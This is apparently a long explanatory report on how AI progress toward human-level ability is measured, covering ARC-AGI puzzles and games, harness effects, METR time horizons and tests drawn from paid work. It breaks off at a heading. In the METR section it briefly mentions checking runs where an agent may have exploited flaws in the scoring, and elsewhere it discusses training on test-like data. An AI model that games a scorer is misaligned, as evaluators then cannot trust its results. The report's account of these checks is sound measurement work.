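Memory storage accounts for ten of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacks, more than any other ability, and neither model scored any points for it. This is because developers freeze a model's numerical weights once training ends, so conversations with users don't change them. During a session, the model can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take in at once, but a new session starts without that text.

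Developers have two main ways around this. One is to make the context window long enough to hold an entire codebase or months of correspondence. The other is retrieval, in which ordinary software searches stored documents for passages relevant to the user's request and pastes them into the context window.

Hendrycks and colleagues call long contexts and retrieval "capability contortions", because each uses a strength to cover for a weakness. Long contexts need a lot of computing power, can overload the model's attention and can't handle work that builds up over weeks. Retrieval also makes up for the model's unreliable grasp of facts from its training. The researchers consider it a poor substitute for a memory that the system updates from its own experience.

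The imaginary office system from earlier reads a file of notes each morning. The notes can record that a certain client pays late, but it is much harder to write down what an accountant picks up in her first six months, such as a sense of which figures look wrong. Even if someone did write it down, the system would have to find the right note at the right moment and work out how to apply it each time.

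Burnell and colleagues see this differently, pointing out that psychologists' distinction between short-term and long-term memory describes mechanisms in the human brain, which machines may not share. They would test only how well a system keeps track of information over time, however it does so. A system that used notes and search would not score lower for relying on them if they worked as well as human memory.

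They do see a difficulty with tools. If a system can look up historical events on the internet, a test of its historical knowledge becomes a test of its search skills. At a minimum, they require that the people who take the test have the same tools as the system.

The tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues describe don't settle the disagreement either. One requires the system to recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day, and an assistant that had saved the address to a file could pass. A test that could distinguish learning from note-taking would have to measure whether a system improves with practice, over weeks, at work without written instructions.

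The alternative to notes is continual learning. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest attaching a small module to the model and continually adjusting the module based on experience. Khoja and Hiscott sort the advances AGI still needs into three sizes: routine engineering, a "standard breakthrough" like the first reasoning models of 2024, and a paradigm shift like the invention of the architecture behind today's language models. They expect routine engineering to close every gap except continual learning, which they think will take a standard breakthrough. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, who said in August 2025 that many ideas close to existing methods might work.

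As recently as March 2026, Burnell and colleagues wrote that many current systems learn only during training or within a context window. Existing benchmarks cover learning poorly, so a real advance in learning might be hard to recognise at first.

Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% on the ten abilities by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He can point to rising scores for most of the ten, but not for continual learning, where both models scored zero. Deutsch's objection that nobody can predict an undiscovered idea applies most to this part of the forecast.

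### DeepMind's framework

The ten faculties in Google DeepMind's framework overlap only partly with the ten abilities in the CHC test. Burnell and colleagues count attention, metacognition, executive functions and social cognition separately. Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across several abilities and cover metacognition mainly through the four points they give for not inventing facts. They also give ten points to speed, which Burnell and colleagues leave off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Both teams started from research on the human mind, so the differences suggest that each list depended a good deal on the team's own choices.

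The main improvement Burnell and colleagues propose is to compare AI systems with a real sample of people. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an educated adult but did not base their scale on test results from a sample of such adults. Burnell and colleagues also want the questions to vary in format and an outside party to check the questions and results. Testers should report a margin of error, because the same system can give very different answers to the same question.

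If a thousand adults took the tests and a system beat 620 of them at reasoning and 90 at learning, its profile would put it at the 62nd percentile for reasoning and the 9th for learning. Burnell and colleagues would want further checks even for a system at the 99th percentile in every ability, because no sample captures the full range of human ability.

The paper contains three hypothetical profiles but none of a real system. To fill the gaps in the tests, Burnell and colleagues launched a contest in March 2026 on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. It offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and the organisers planned to announce the winners on 1 June. The contest can supply some of the missing tests, but someone would still have to give them to a large sample of people before any system could have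 a full profile.

### Do human tests work on machines?

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it claims to measure. Intelligence tests for people can be short because human mental abilities are correlated. Someone who solves a dozen unfamiliar pattern puzzles will probably reason well on other tasks too, so the puzzles can indicate a much wider ability. Psychologists found that correlation by comparing people with one another, and it may not hold for machines. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but had no lasting memory, which would be a very strange combination in a healthy adult.

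Low scores on pattern puzzles do not seem to show that AI models reason poorly. Khoja and Hiscott report that models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic test of visual reasoning. When testers described the same puzzles in words, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The original version apparently measured how well the models could interpret images. GPT-5 may therefore have lost points for induction because of weak visual processing, for which it had already lost points in a separate category.

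There is also some evidence on whether abilities that psychologists separate in people are distinct in machines. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. If knowledge and reasoning were distinct abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not.

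Desai and colleagues then took pairs of benchmarks and tried to predict which questions each model would get right, first by assuming that one underlying trait drove the results on both benchmarks and then by allowing a separate trait for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect prediction, separate traits improved the predictions by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested knowledge and the other reasoning, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. By this measure, the reasoning benchmarks differed from one another slightly more than they differed from the knowledge benchmarks.

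The way a benchmark collects and marks answers also affected the rankings. In one analysis, a shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. One popular test of social bias gave rankings closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. In a sample question, John and Maria often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get this wrong because of bias or because it misreads the question.

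These results undermine the habit of treating a "knowledge" score and a "reasoning" score as independent evidence, but they don't show that machines have only one ability. The open models in the study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and a very large model will usually beat a very small one at everything, which raises all the correlations. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for the models' general strength. Their capability benchmarks also covered only four areas, which did not include long-term memory. Even if they had included it, an ability on which every model scores zero can't show up in correlations, because the scores don't vary.

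Many benchmarks have more basic problems. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers presenting them defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, and just over half gave any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of its subject. More than a quarter of the benchmarks used at least some questions chosen because they were easy to obtain.

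Convenient questions can mislead in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it would handle larger numbers.

The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, including some influential ones. So its percentages describe academic practice a few years ago better than they describe the tests that companies now cite when they talk about AGI. Also, when two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately well.

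Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated some of these problems. They define each ability by tasks instead of fixed sets of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time and reword questions that may have been in a model's training data. They usually treat a high score on a particular dataset as necessary for a task but not sufficient. The drawback is that the scores depend heavily on the grader. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people could arrive at different AGI scores, and they have not reported how closely independent graders would agree on GPT-5's.

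They also acknowledge that equal weighting is only one reasonable choice. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%.

Burnell and colleagues expect that some of the human faculties on their list will turn out not to matter for machines, and that machines will have others that people lack. Some machines already perceive the world through laser scanning, for example. They also say that researchers have not yet shown how a weakness in each faculty affects real work.

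Both approaches have a simpler defence. If AGI means matching people, testers should check for the things people can do, whatever goes on inside the machine. The pattern of correlations found in people matters only when testers use a few tasks to represent a broad ability, and they can rely on it less by using many varied tasks for each ability. Until they do, the low scores in a profile are probably more informative than the high ones. When a system fails a task that nearly everyone can do, and testers have ruled out problems with the test format or image processing, it clearly lacks something that people have. A pass is harder to interpret because the system may have used a method that works only on that test.

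## How well do AI systems learn tasks they have never seen?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, based his definition of intelligence on the difference between a system that has learned something general and one that has learned only to pass a particular test. He argued that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a given task by supplying enough training data or building in enough knowledge. Skill gained this way is weak evidence of how the system would handle a task that nobody had prepared it for.

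Chollet concludes that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence in a machine, unless the task is itself to learn a wide range of new tasks. People easily miss this because skill does indicate intelligence in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that are useful for many other tasks. A chess program may instead owe its strength to its programmers' knowledge or to millions of practice games.

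### Chollet's formula

Chollet turned his standard of learning efficiency, which he calls skill-acquisition efficiency, into a formula. Simplified, it is:

Intelligence = average, over the tasks in scope, of (value × skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

The scope is the set of tasks that the system can learn to do well enough and that the tester cares about. The value of a task is how much the tester cares about it. Priors are the part of the solution that the system has before it practises. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during practice. If a fast learner grasps a task after ten rounds, another ninety add nothing to its experience, but all hundred count for a slow learner that needs them.

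Generalisation difficulty is how far the real task departs from what practice alone would suggest. It is high when the simplest rule that worked during practice needs a lot of rewriting to handle the real task. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees two points on a line, one at −0.75 labelled "false" and one at 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule is that everything above zero is true, but this rule fails on a new point at −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right.

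Chollet measures priors, experience and difficulty by the length of computer programs. His measures of priors and difficulty both use the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the fraction of that program that the system effectively contains at the start. Difficulty is the fraction still missing from the system's starting state and the shortest program that worked perfectly during practice, taken together.

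Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.9 on an invented task with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The first had priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so it scores (0.9 × 1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 1.5. The second had priors of 0.3 and experience of 0.6, so it scores (0.9 × 1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.5. By this measure, the first is three times as intelligent on this task, although both perform it equally well. A system that could do the task from the outset would score close to zero, because the task would have almost no generalisation difficulty for it.

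Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula for a real system, because no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet also thought it impractical to measure everything a system knows beforehand. He recommended comparing systems that rely on similar priors, and he designed a set of puzzles that require very few.

### Grid puzzles

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and inside versus outside, which limits the prior knowledge a solver needs. The small number of examples limits how much experience it can draw on, and the use of a new rule in every puzzle is meant to make the task difficult.

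Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) lists typical puzzle rules, one of which is to keep only the largest shape. In the first example of an invented puzzle that uses this rule, the "before" grid contains a blue shape of seven cells on the left, a red shape of four cells and a single green cell. The "after" grid contains only the blue shape, so the rule could be to keep the blue shape, the leftmost shape or the largest shape. In the second example, only the largest shape remains, and it is red and on the right, which rules out keeping the blue or leftmost shape. The solver then gets a grid whose largest shape is green and has to produce a new grid containing only that shape.

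People take about 30 seconds to solve an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, but the puzzles were hard for machines for years. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best contest score reached 53.5%, helped by models that continued training during the test. Late that year, OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, were the breakthrough for language models. Models that answer immediately still did poorly in March 2026.

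ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles use the same kind of grids but each combines several rules or steps, so a person takes about five minutes to solve an average one. The best AI systems scored about 3% in May 2025 and over 90% in 2026.

Some of this rise may come from training on puzzles like those in the test. The foundation keeps its test puzzles private, but a model can generate similar ones, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes this has happened, whether deliberately or not. It cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which was given a grid of numbers and reasoned that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. ARC assigns those colours to those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. This is good evidence that the training data contained plenty of ARC material, though it can't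 show how much that material raised the score.

Cognizant's experiment shows how far data and built-in knowledge can take a model. Its researchers trained a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, only on ARC data. They designed it around the two-dimensional layout of the grids, which is a prior in Chollet's sense. It solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles but scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. For ARC-AGI-1, training and answering together took a little over four hours on one chip.

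### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation, which Chollet set up with Mike Knoop, switched its benchmark from puzzles to small games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the first major change of format since 2019. Each ARC-AGI-3 game, or environment, is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The foundation tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what counts as winning.

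One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. New players aren't told this. They have to work out which cells they control, what blocks the way and what ends the level by making moves and watching what changes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a separate trial in which Astra could run its own code. The model first wrote a program to solve the maze, then added a second for combat and a third to model the patrols. A fourth checked Astra's predictions against what it saw. Together the programs formed a world model, a representation of how the game works that Astra could use to predict and plan.

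The official test scores each level by comparing the system's number of actions with a human baseline:

Level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, a system that takes 10 gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 50 gets 4%. A system that needs 100 actions would get 1% by the formula, but in practice it would get nothing, because the foundation stops each run at five times the human median to save money. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but no game can score above 100% overall. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third, so a system that matches people on the first four levels and fails the fifth gets 67%.

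The number of actions roughly stands in for experience in Chollet's formula. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking time doesn't lower the score, so a system may compute for hours between moves. Prior knowledge remains a problem. The games avoid letters, numbers and familiar symbols, which limits what a player needs to know, but this doesn't measure what a language model has learned about games from its training data. The human players had presumably seen video games too.

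The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but it considered a game for inclusion if as few as two of the ten members of the public who tried it could finish. The baseline for a level excludes everyone who got stuck and is roughly the median among those who finished, so a typical person would score well below 100%. The baseline was stricter at launch, when it was the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the top model scored 0.37%. In April the foundation published revised rules and results, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%.

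Scores on ARC-AGI-3 at first stayed below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Then GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

### One model, two scores

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same set of private games. ARC Prize had run it with two different harnesses.

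With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward notes that it writes. If it doesn't note that a blue cell opened a door, it may have to discover this again. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction to condense the earlier conversation when it grows too long. Neither feature gives the model hints about the games.

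| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
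| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The most surprising result is in the bottom row. Astra with reasoning switched off in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With reasoning off, the model should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit presumably comes from keeping a fuller record of the game. The adapter runs were also cheaper and faster, perhaps because the model didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly.

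GPT-5.6 Sol gained from these features before Astra did. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that they had tripled Sol's score. With them enabled, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Astra's 62.7% is the score that can be compared with those of other companies' models, because the Standard harness gives them all the same minimal interface. Many reports, including TNW's launch coverage, as it admits, instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

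The adapter figure seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players could remember their earlier moves. Someone who forgot everything except a few notes after each move would probably do badly too. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which is a reasonable demand on a machine but harder than what the foundation asked of people. Either way, the harness helps the model remember the current game but doesn't supply the lasting memory across tasks that GPT-5 lacked.

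A harness can also contain much or all of the solution. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one while working on a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but the score in another game stayed at 0%. The strategies the researchers had supplied didn't transfer. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, governs scores on the benchmark, but the foundation took the 97.1% as evidence that perception wasn't what held models back. That inference is safe for the game Opus 4.6 solved, but less so for the other game.

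For the same reason, self-reported scores call for caution. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness. ARC Prize doesn't verify results from custom harnesses by default. A perfect score on the public games would mean little, and the foundation demonstrated this by releasing a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions.

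### What a perfect score proves

Astra's results are strong evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar game quickly. With the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The designers had expected that even an AI that solved the games would need many more moves than people, but they found that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it works out the rules. In OpenAI's launch announcement, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, described the result as effectively human parity on the benchmark.

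It is less clear how much of this ability came from training on similar games. The foundation made the private games different from the public ones, and treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. Memorising solutions is therefore an unlikely explanation. But a company could still train a model on thousands of invented games in the same format, which the foundation lists as a form of overfitting, and outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data to rule this out.

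Astra's efficiency also depends on what the tester counts. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's 2019 paper also allows for measures based on computing, energy or time, which could easily produce a different ranking.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It had warned at the launch that saturation, the point where top scores leave no room to separate systems, would not prove AGI. The games are small and closed, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. In spring 2026, when the best models scored below 1%, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The two statements are compatible, but anyone who remembers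 only Chollet's may feel that the foundation has changed its standard.

This complaint is old. The historian Pamela McCorduck described an "AI effect", in which critics respond to each success by saying that the task never required real thinking. Chollet replied in 2019 that the critics had a point. He argued that the intelligence in a chess program belonged mainly to the people who wrote it, and that it was a mistake to treat chess as a test of intelligence.

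That reply works less well for a benchmark that Chollet designed himself. The foundation argues that the tests have changed but its definition of AGI has not. It still defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and no single test covers that. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes each version as a response to limitations exposed by progress on the previous one. The first required finding a rule from a few examples, the second required finding several rules in combination, and the third required exploring and discovering a goal. The third version did test something new, because a model that has all the examples in front of it never has to decide what to try next.

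This defence is sound, but it limits what a low score can show. The foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so every new version will start with a wide gap between them, however capable the models are. The 0.5% score of March 2026 therefore didn't measure how close AI was to AGI. How long each gap lasts is a better indication of progress. The gap lasted about five years on ARC-AGI-1, roughly one year on ARC-AGI-2, and six months on ARC-AGI-3. Companies now prepare for these tests, which probably explains some of the acceleration, but designers also seem to find it harder to devise short, self-contained tasks that the best models can't soon solve.

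OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The next day, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The gain would be a tenth of a point if the model used the adapter, but a much more significant 37 points if it used the Standard harness.

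ARC Prize says it is exploring how its next generation of benchmarks could evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. Every version so far has used tasks that ordinary people could do without preparation, so it was easy to interpret a low score as a sign that machines lacked an ability people have. But most people have never made a scientific discovery or improved an AI system. If the next test requires that, a machine could fail it and still match most people, and the complaint about moving goalposts would be much harder to answer.

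## What do high test scores leave out about real work?

Every game in ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules, and software checks whether the player has won. Jobs are rarely like that. An accountant, for example, has to find out what a client wants and get the accounts right nearly every time. A system with excellent test scores may do this badly, because most tests give clear instructions and it can score well on them while still failing often.

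### How METR measures a time horizon

Many forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a system can handle by how long those tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set METR (2026) introduced in January contains 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and software can mark the result.

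METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow person has less effect than in an ordinary average. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. METR then runs the AI agent on each task several times, records how often it succeeds, and checks suspicious runs in case the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring.

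Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. In a March post about its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to:

Success rate = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives one half when t = h. The slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is four hours, the 80% horizon is one hour when β is 1 and 15 minutes when β is 0.5.

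METR's January results show how quickly the horizons have grown and how uncertain each of them is.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon, in minutes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

Between 2019 and 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

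### Too few long tasks

This set of tasks is now too easy to measure the best models well. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the set nearly saturated. Only 31 tasks take eight hours or more, METR has timed people on just five of those, and none takes longer than 30 hours. When a model completes most of the long tasks, there is little data near its 50% horizon to constrain the fitted curve.

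A handful of tasks can make a large difference to a model's measured time horizon. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but at 7 hours 11 minutes when it excluded the tasks that are public online. METR suspects that the drop just reflects how few tasks there are. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the ones responsible for most of the difference. Since May 2026, METR's chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

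Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. The statistician William Fithian re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. About three of the four doublings in time horizon between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell between 2 and 30 minutes, so progress in those two years was probably less impressive than it looked. The growth since then can't be explained this way, because it involved longer tasks, where difficulty rises more steeply.

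The pace of growth is more certain than any single horizon. In late November the blogger ErnestScribbler recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all too long or all too short, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

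*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

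### From half the time to four times in five

A 50% horizon is a poor guide to work where mistakes have serious consequences. If an agent fails half the time and nobody can tell which half, someone has to check everything it does.

In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple rule for estimating performance at higher success rates. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human time. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. In general:

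Success rate = (1/2)^(t ÷ 50% horizon)

Setting the success rate to 0.8 and solving for t gives:

80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

METR's first measurement of Claude Opus 4.5 gave a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes under Ord's rule. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR's 80% horizon was 27 minutes. For tasks of that length, Ord's rule implies a failure rate of about 6%, compared with 20% on METR's curve.

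One explanation is that the failure rate isn't constant. Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers and doctors use to study survival:

Success rate = exp[−(t/λ)^k]

Here λ sets the timescale, and k sets how the risk of failure changes during a task. If k is 1, the risk is constant, as in Ord's rule. If k is below 1, the risk falls as the agent gets further into the task. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord notes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that most models cluster around a k of 0.6. With that value, the ratio between the horizons falls from 0.32 to about 0.15, and Opus 4.5's predicted 80% horizon falls from 93 minutes to about 44. A falling failure rate could therefore explain about three quarters of the gap.

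A falling failure rate may mean that agents recover from early mistakes, or that some tasks are much easier for them than others of the same length. METR's results for GPT-5 support the second explanation. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learns which tasks fall into each group could get much better than 50% reliability from such a system.

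People also show a wide gap between their 50% and 80% horizons. Hamilton estimated a k of about 0.37 for humans, which would give someone with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes an 80% horizon of about 14 minutes. However, the human data combine people of different ability, and Ord points out that this alone could make the failure rate seem to fall as a task goes on.

Both of the original figures for Opus 4.5 are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of 289 minutes ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the 80% horizon could be anywhere between 35 minutes and nearly seven hours under Ord's rule. METR takes the 80% horizon of 27 minutes from the same curve as the 50% horizon, so the two are not independent measurements. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten that curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one.

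METR showed how strong this effect is by treating Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to Opus 4.5, its horizons would be 188 and 54 minutes, a ratio of 0.29, which is close to Ord's original rule. Its 80% horizon of 27 minutes is therefore weak evidence that it was unusually unreliable. Even with these changes, though, its 80% horizon would be less than a third of its 50% horizon.

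Much useful work requires 99% reliability, but estimates of how long a task AI can complete that reliably are close to guesses. METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit the existing data about equally well, but Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring this horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

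### Tests taken from paid work

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from freelance projects. According to The Decoder, the index contains 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and count a project as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good.

UNU's *Beyond the Hype* gives the first results, in which an agent called Manus led with 2.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.1% and GPT-5 scored 1.7%. Eight months later, the best agent, Claude Fable 5, reached 16.1%, about twice the 8.3% of Opus 4.8, but still fell short on five projects in six. The index scores a project that a person could fix in ten minutes the same as a useless one, so it measures how often AI can replace a freelancer, not how much it can help one.

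OpenAI's GDPval (2025) made AI look much closer to professional standard than the Remote Labor Index did. Experienced professionals compared AI and human work on tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index reported its figure of 2.5% a few weeks later. The difference probably has a lot to do with how much of a job each test covers. GDPval gave the model precise instructions for one piece of work, while a freelancer often has to deliver a whole project.

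SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real programming problems from open-source projects, with automatic tests that determine whether the AI's code works. METR (2026) asked four developers who maintain three of these projects to review 296 AI contributions. The developers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. According to a summary by daily.dev, some of the rejected code was poorly written, some broke other parts of the program and some failed at its main purpose.

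The agents in this study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, as a human developer would. METR therefore doesn't claim they couldn't write acceptable code. But the study shows that a pass rate can overstate how much finished work an agent delivers without help.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

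In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these figures and similar ones from Google to calculate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of this gap arises because METR times capable outsiders, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would still leave the benchmark estimates about three to four times longer.

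Agents have also tried to produce complete pieces of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that engineering skill is no longer the main thing agents lack.

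### Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

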